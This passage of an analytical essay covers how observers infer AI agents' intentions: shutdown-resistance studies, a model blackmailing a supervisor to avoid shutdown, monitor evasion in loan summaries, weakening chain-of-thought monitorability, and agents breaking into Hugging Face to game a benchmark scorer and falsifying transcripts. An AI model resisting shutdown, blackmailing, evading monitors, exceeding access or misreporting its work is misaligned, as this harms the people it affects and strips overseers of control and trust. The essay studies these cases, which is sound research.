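The assumption about rewards rules out potential shaping, because a shaped reward also depends on the state the agent has just left. The assumption of optimal choice is the most questionable, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that the result depends on it. Their perfect avoider would choose the worse state in every comparison, and the procedure would return a reward function with its preferences reversed. An agent indifferent to everything could choose arbitrarily, and the observer would credit it with preferences it doesn't have. Amin and Singh accept this second failure as unavoidable.

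Real observers can't make each action lead wherever they like, but they can often choose among a limited set of environments. Amin and Singh suggest picking the environment that will rule out the most reward functions even if the agent responds in the least informative way. They tested an approximation of this rule on simulated 10 by 10 mazes, in which one square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, the largest error in any square's estimated worth averaged more than 5 points, even for the best method. After 25 mazes, it averaged 0.27 with mazes chosen by the approximate rule, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that picked mazes at random.

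In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) allow for some noise in the agent's choices. Their observer picks the environment in which its current estimate of the reward function would lead to the worst decisions. In one example, an agent walks to the nearest of three goals while avoiding lava. Watching it repeatedly in one maze would reveal only the nearest goal. After choosing three mazes and watching the agent in each, the observer had located all three goals and most of the lava.

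### Asking a simulator "what if"

Trying out new situations with cars on the road can be dangerous, so Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026) use a simulator in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*. In their system, AXIS, a language model answers questions such as "Why did vehicle 0 change lanes left?" by running experiments. It can remove a vehicle, add one, change how one acts from a chosen moment onward, or ask what a vehicle was doing. After up to ten rounds, it writes an explanation.

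In one scenario, vehicle 1 cuts in front of vehicle 0 and slows down to turn right. Vehicle 0 then moves to the left lane. When AXIS removes vehicle 1 from the simulation, vehicle 0 stays in its lane. When AXIS keeps vehicle 1 and makes vehicle 0 stay in its lane, driving is less safe and efficient. These results suggest that vehicle 0 changed lanes to avoid being held up. Without the simulator, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrongly said that vehicle 0 changed lanes because vehicle 1 had moved ahead and created space.

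The researchers tested five language models on ten driving scenarios. Another model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, rated the correctness of their explanations from 1 to 5 against an expert's account, and used the explanations to predict a vehicle's goal and next action. Each cell gives the result without AXIS, then with it.

| Model writing the explanation | Correctness | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
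|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Without an explanation, the judge correctly predicted 56% of goals and 53% of actions. The explanations written without a simulator therefore barely helped it predict goals, and AXIS improved on them for four of the five models. The gains are uncertain, because each percentage has a standard error of about ten points. The AXIS scores also come from the best-rated explanation in any round, whereas each model had only one attempt without the simulator. No people rated the explanations, although Gyevnár and colleagues recommend a study with people as the next step.

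AXIS did worse when a vehicle behaved irrationally or was hidden from view. The language models seemed to assume that everyone drove sensibly, so they never tried making a vehicle act irrationally and couldn't test irrationality as an explanation.

For an opaque agent, the larger problem is that AXIS needs a simulator that approximates how all the vehicles choose their actions, and its answers describe the simulated drivers rather than the real ones. If the real driver changed lanes out of habit and would have done so even on an empty road, a simulator that models only sensible drivers will still show vehicle 1 as the cause. The language models also received the simulated vehicle's rewards for each experiment, which an observer of an opaque agent wouldn't have. Running the agent's own program inside the simulator would avoid having to guess its policy, even if nobody could understand the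 program.

### Agents that know about the test

All these methods assume that the agent behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. An agent that recognises the test may not.

An agent is sometimes easier to understand when it knows about the observer. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) describes agents that choose the plan from which an observer can best infer their goal. A cooperative passenger heading for the domestic gate would step left at the entrance even without a barrier.

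An agent may also have a reason to hide its goal. *Game-theoretic Goal Recognition Models with Applications to Security Domains* (Ang, Chan and colleagues, 2017) argues that the wcd is then the wrong measure, because it assumes that agents take an optimal route without considering who is watching. The paper models the situation as a game between an attacker and a defender. Each step lowers the attacker's utility, and the defender gains whenever it protects the right target. The defender can also block a limited number of passages before the game starts. Solving the game gives the defender the best strategy against an attacker who responds as well as possible, but it doesn't guarantee that the attacker's goal will become clear before the attack.

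More tests don't necessarily help if the agent can recognise them. Suppose half the drivers on a road want to obey the speed limit and the other half to go as fast as they can. Law-abiding drivers keep to the limit at a speed camera with probability 0.95. Fast drivers do so with probability 0.05 if they don't notice the camera and 0.95 if they do. If no fast driver notices cameras, seeing someone keep to the limit at one camera raises the probability that they are law-abiding from 50% to 95%. If half the fast drivers always notice cameras, the probability rises only to 66%. It never exceeds 67%, however many cameras the driver passes at a legal speed, because additional cameras only help rule out the fast drivers who don't notice them.

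Bad behaviour in a test can also mislead. Someone in a driving simulator may speed because nobody can get hurt. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) makes a similar point about language models, which may behave well because they detect a test, or badly because they detect that their actions have no real consequences.

An agent that recognises a test doesn't always change its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites mixed evidence on whether language models do, and calls test awareness the blind spot of any behavioural instrument. An observer can look for a difference by comparing the agent's behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary behaviour. This works best for common situations, but observers often design tests because the situation they care about is rare.

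## Can the intentions of language-model agents be established?

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run programs, read files or send messages over many steps. Nobody can read an intention directly from its neural network. But such agents often write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers can record and alter the activity inside some of them. An observer can therefore compare what an agent does with the reasons it gives and with what its network represents.

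### Models that interfered with a shutdown

In May 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, gave several models some simple maths problems. After the third problem, each model received a message that the machine would shut down when it requested the next one. The researchers had instructed the models to allow this. As TechRepublic reported in *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts*, OpenAI's codex-mini prevented the shutdown in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in seven and o4-mini in one. Models from Anthropic, Google and xAI complied in every run. Resistance was more common when the researchers left out the instruction to allow the shutdown.

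*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a larger study in which Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 leading models a similar list of problems. A model counted as resisting if it answered further questions after it should have shut down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to comply with a shutdown reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when it was also told to comply even if this interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

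One explanation is that the models interfered out of self-preservation. Nobody had asked them to stay on, and some did so despite being explicitly told not to. But they also had a task, and shutting down would have stopped them from finishing it.

### Rewording the instructions

Google DeepMind researchers suspected that the models were unsure which instruction took priority. They built a similar test for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and varied the wording. The table shows how often Gemini complied immediately across 1,000 runs of each version.

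| Instructions and situation | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| The model may receive a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes precedence over everything else, and the way to comply is to request the next problem | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| The shutdown comes after the model has finished its task | 100% |

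Gemini complied with the shutdown in 7% of runs, but it did not necessarily sabotage the shutdown in the other 93%, because the researchers counted every other action as non-compliance, including handing in answers early or saving work. When they clarified the instructions, they changed two things at once by explaining both what took priority and how to comply. They explained how to comply because Gemini had sometimes stopped without requesting the next problem, apparently thinking that this was compliance.

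The clarified instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs of each version. Thorstad treats this as one of several reasons for caution about the earlier results. The others are that the study used a single task involving no significant harm, and that most of the resistance that survived clearer instructions came from one model. However, in the DeepMind researchers' own test, Palisade's clarified wording worked less well than their own wording. Small differences in wording matter a great deal, so any single figure for "shutdown resistance" is hard to interpret.

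### Staying on as a means

The version in which the shutdown comes after the task is the most informative, because it distinguishes staying on as a means from staying on as an end. All three models complied once the maths was finished, like the robot that stops resisting once the coffee has arrived. This suggests that they had interfered with the shutdown in order to finish the maths. If an outcome is intended whenever it is a reason for the action, these models did intend to stay on, but as a means of finishing the task.

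The two teams disagree less than this history suggests. A member of the Palisade team has since said that they too attribute the resistance largely to a drive to complete tasks, and never claimed that the models had a general survival motive.

The experiments still do not rule out a weak preference for staying on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model assigns a value of 5 to finishing its task, 3 to obeying an ordinary shutdown message, 10 to obeying a clear rule that shutdown comes first, and 1 to staying on for its own sake.

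| Situation | Value of resisting | Value of complying | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task unfinished, ordinary message | 5 + 1 = 6 | 3 | Resists |
| Task unfinished, clear rule | 5 + 1 = 6 | 10 | Complies |
| Task finished, ordinary message | 1 | 3 | Complies |

A model that did not value staying on at all would do the same in all three situations. The two models would behave differently only if almost nothing else were at stake, for example if they were free to choose whether to shut down.

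Some AI safety researchers reply that resisting shutdown to complete a task is already the behaviour they worry about. A shutdown would interfere with almost any task, so a model doesn't need a lasting wish to survive. It can work out during each task that it has to stay on. Thorstad objects that an agent may also have goals that count against staying on, such as respecting people's preferences, so it won't necessarily try to stay on just because doing so would serve one of its goals. Both points seem right, and they make the balance between an agent's goals more important than whether it has a survival drive.

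Gemini's written reasoning suggested another explanation. In a third of the runs where it had no advance warning and didn't comply, its reasoning considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. There were fewer noncompliant runs with a warning, but 89% of them included this reasoning. A model that takes the message for a puzzle may be trying to do what the researchers want.

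### What other tests added

An unfinished task doesn't explain every case. Thorstad recounts an experiment by Lynch and colleagues (2025) in which Claude 4, an Anthropic model, read fictional emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

In another version of the experiment, the researchers gave the models no explicit goal and used emails stating that the replacement would have the same aims. Most models still resorted to blackmail. In their written reasons, some called self-preservation critical, while others argued that losing them would harm the company or doubted the emails' description of the replacement. The researchers suspected that the blackmail came from a combination of self-preservation, poor reasoning and distrust of the setup.

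In April, Fortune (2026) reported on University of California experiments in which models acted to preserve other models. A drive for self-preservation wouldn't predict this, nor would a drive to finish a task, unless the task depended on the other model. The researchers left the explanation open, but suggested that the models might be reproducing patterns in human data or might have "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents".

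### Comparing actions with internal representations

In all these tests, researchers infer a motive from what models do and write. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also examined a model's internal representations. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through mazes one step at a time towards a marked square. The model received the whole maze as text, so no part of it was hidden.

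The behavioural tests compared each of the model's moves with the best available ones. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from no walls to a full labyrinth. The model made more mistakes in mazes that were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the model was responding to the goal's position rather than following a habit such as moving right.

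The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Without a door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. In a maze with two equally short routes, it picked up a useless key on one of them in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, but an observer who saw only these runs might have concluded that it wanted the key.

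To study what the model represented, the researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's activity. The best probe used the activity just before the model began to reason to predict what was in each square, and it was right about 70% of the time. It usually misplaced the agent and the goal, but by less than two squares on average, even in the largest mazes. It was worse at locating walls.

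With the resulting map, researchers can check whether a bad move would have been a good one if the maze were as the model represented it. Inverse planning has to guess at the agent's beliefs to answer this question. The table gives the results for three of the six wall densities.

| Wall density | Moves that were best in the real maze | Moves that were best on the decoded map | Mistakes that were best on the decoded map |
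|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

On average, 58% of the mistakes fitted the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness. That is plausible, but some mistakes will fit a wrong map by chance. In an open maze, two of the four possible moves usually bring the agent closer to its goal, so many bad moves would fit even a map with the goal in a random place. Overall, slightly more of the model's moves fitted the real maze than the decoded map. The decoded map did better when the researchers allowed for several possible positions of the agent and the goal, but this also makes it easier for a move to count as correct.

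Other probes were used to predict the next ten moves from the model's activity at a single moment. After the model had reasoned, the best probe predicted the next move correctly in 66% of cases, compared with 42% before it reasoned and 25% for guessing. Using activity from before the reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly in only 7% of cases, though guessing would succeed in 0.1%. Larger probes weren't consistently better, which suggests that the plan was already present in the model's activity rather than computed by the probes. The map of the maze, unlike the next move, was harder to decode after the reasoning than before it.

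Reading information from a network doesn't show that the network uses it. To test this, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's internal activity with its activity on a maze where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when they altered all the layers at once, at particular points in the text. Changing one layer at the points where the probes had worked had no effect, so the link between the decoded maps and the model's actions is still a correlation.

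The researchers in the study had also stated the model's goal in the prompt. The internal evidence helped explain how the model pursued that goal and why it sometimes failed. Finding a goal that nobody has specified is harder, and checking whether the answer is correct is even harder.

### Why examples of deception are hard to label

A detector for deceptive intent would be an obvious use of internal evidence. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers currently have no good way to test one. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. Testing a detector requires examples known to be deceptive and others known to be honest. But to label an example, someone must know what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve.

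False statements alone do not show that a language model intends to deceive. A stick insect misleads birds by its shape, without doing anything. An opossum that plays dead is reacting to a threat by instinct. A poker player who bluffs acts on a belief about what the opponent thinks, and would act differently if that belief changed. Smith and colleagues want a detector for deception like the poker player's, but model behaviour that looks like bluffing may be closer to the opossum's.

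In one example, a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out to play. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is obviously sceptical, the second explanation seems more likely. Researchers can run similar tests on a language model by changing what it is likely to believe about its audience.

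Smith and colleagues discuss an experiment by other researchers in which the model's intention is unclear. The model wrote summaries of loan applications, and training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities. A monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality, and the model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically instead. It may have planned to get past the monitor, or it may have acquired a reflex to write harsher summaries for some nationalities, without representing the monitor at all. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely because the training task was so narrow, but say that finding out would take further investigation.

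Role-play also makes a model's intentions hard to establish. Researchers have had difficulty getting models to deceive in their usual role as an honest assistant, so they often use fictional scenarios that encourage deception. The model may then be trying to mislead someone, or it may be following an instruction to write lines for a deceptive character. A prompt can also change what the model believes. If a model contradicts something it said in another conversation, it may be lying, or it may have accepted new information in the prompt.

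These doubts affect how one should interpret a detector's score. If 90 of 100 examples labelled "deceptive" are actually role-play, a detector that recognises only role-play will flag 90% of the examples but none of the real deception.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem:

- A detector could look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever the model's purpose. This removes the need to know its goal but not its beliefs.
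- Researchers could train a model to deceive. They would still have to find out whether it had learned to pursue a deceptive goal or only to respond to a cue.
- They could collect examples from ordinary use, where deception is less artificial, although they would still have to interpret the examples.
- They could hope that a detector trained on simple cases will also work on strategic ones. Testing this requires strategic examples, which are what they lack.

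They think all these approaches would help but none is sufficient alone. Their argument implies that a high score on existing examples is weak evidence that a detector will work on an agent that is strategically hiding its goals. A detector might still work well without anyone being able to demonstrate it.

### The reasons that agents write down

Smith and colleagues also consider using a model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, to label examples. They regard this as sound for the models of 2025 but possibly not for later ones. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this reasoning offers an unusual opportunity to look for an intent to misbehave, but they warn that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that the opportunity may be fragile.

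An agent's admission of deception is much better evidence of its intentions than an innocent explanation is, as long as the agent isn't role-playing. Suppose that an honest agent gives an innocent explanation 99% of the time and a deceptive agent does so 90% of the time. If they admit to deception the rest of the time (1% and 10%), an innocent explanation multiplies the odds that an agent is honest by only 1.1, while an admission multiplies the odds that it is deceptive by ten.

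Reading a model's reasoning works best when the model needs to write down its thoughts and doesn't tailor what it writes to a reader. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives evidence that both conditions are weakening. Models that predict text better before further training can do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor in this way. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, likewise reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

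### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, investigators at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had to interpret the actions of AI agents without knowing whose they were. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the agents, acting autonomously, broke into part of the company's systems. The investigators used AI to help reconstruct the intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events. The company called it a campaign by an attacker and reported it to law enforcement. That interpretation was reasonable, since the agents had taken credentials and reached internal data.

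Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own models. It had been testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI said the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and had broken in to obtain the solutions.

Investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research then examined the agents' written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found a somewhat different motive. The roughly 700 agents involved seemed mainly interested in how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the permitted way. In a summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, lists the search for solutions as a less common reason and adds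 that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

The agents' choice of problems supports the view that they were pursuing their tasks. OpenAI's August report says that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. Agents that wanted to attack someone for the sake of it would have had little reason to do so mainly when their own task was hopeless.

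An agent can intend an attack as a means of completing its task. It can break into a company to learn about a scorer, much as a bank robber frightens the clerk to get the money. OpenAI's report calls the actions "unintended" and a byproduct of attempting the evaluation, which is accurate about what OpenAI intended. According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help them cheat. Whether an agent attacks as a means or for its own sake matters most for predicting its behaviour. An agent that wants a passing score would probably have left Hugging Face alone if it had already known how to get one.

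METR's conclusions also have limits. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. These agents made errors, some of which went unnoticed for a while. The agents under investigation had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases the investigators found were obvious, small-scale tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

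### What each kind of evidence can rule out

Actions are most useful for ruling out strong goals. Gemini never resisted in 1,000 runs under the clearest instructions. If its true rate of resistance had been above 0.3%, the chance of seeing at least one case would have been more than 95%. Gemini therefore almost certainly had no wish to survive strong enough to override those instructions regularly in that test. The result doesn't exclude a weaker wish, or one that would appear only in a situation Gemini believed was real.

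If an agent writes that an action is outside its task and then takes it, an observer can rule out ignorance of the task's limits as the explanation. If the agent writes nothing, the observer can rule out much less, because a model may reason without writing or may have learned not to mention certain things. A stated reason may have had no influence on the action, but researchers can test whether it did. When Gemini resisted shutdown, it wrote that it needed to finish its task. The DeepMind team then arranged for the shutdown to come after the task, and the resistance disappeared.

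Internal evidence can show that an agent had a particular piece of information, even if the agent never mentioned it. A probe's failure to find information is weaker evidence that the agent lacked it. In the 11 by 11 mazes, the simplest probe used by Arghal and colleagues identified 39% of the squares correctly, while a more flexible one identified 76% from the same activity. A researcher who tried only the simple probe would have greatly underestimated what the model represented.

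Ruling out a motive with internal evidence is even harder, because it requires showing that the motive makes no difference to what the agent does. To exclude self-preservation as a reason for resisting a shutdown, researchers would have to find where the model represents its own survival, remove that representation without damaging anything else, and observe the same resistance. With current methods, even redirecting a model's steps in a small maze required changes to every layer of the network.
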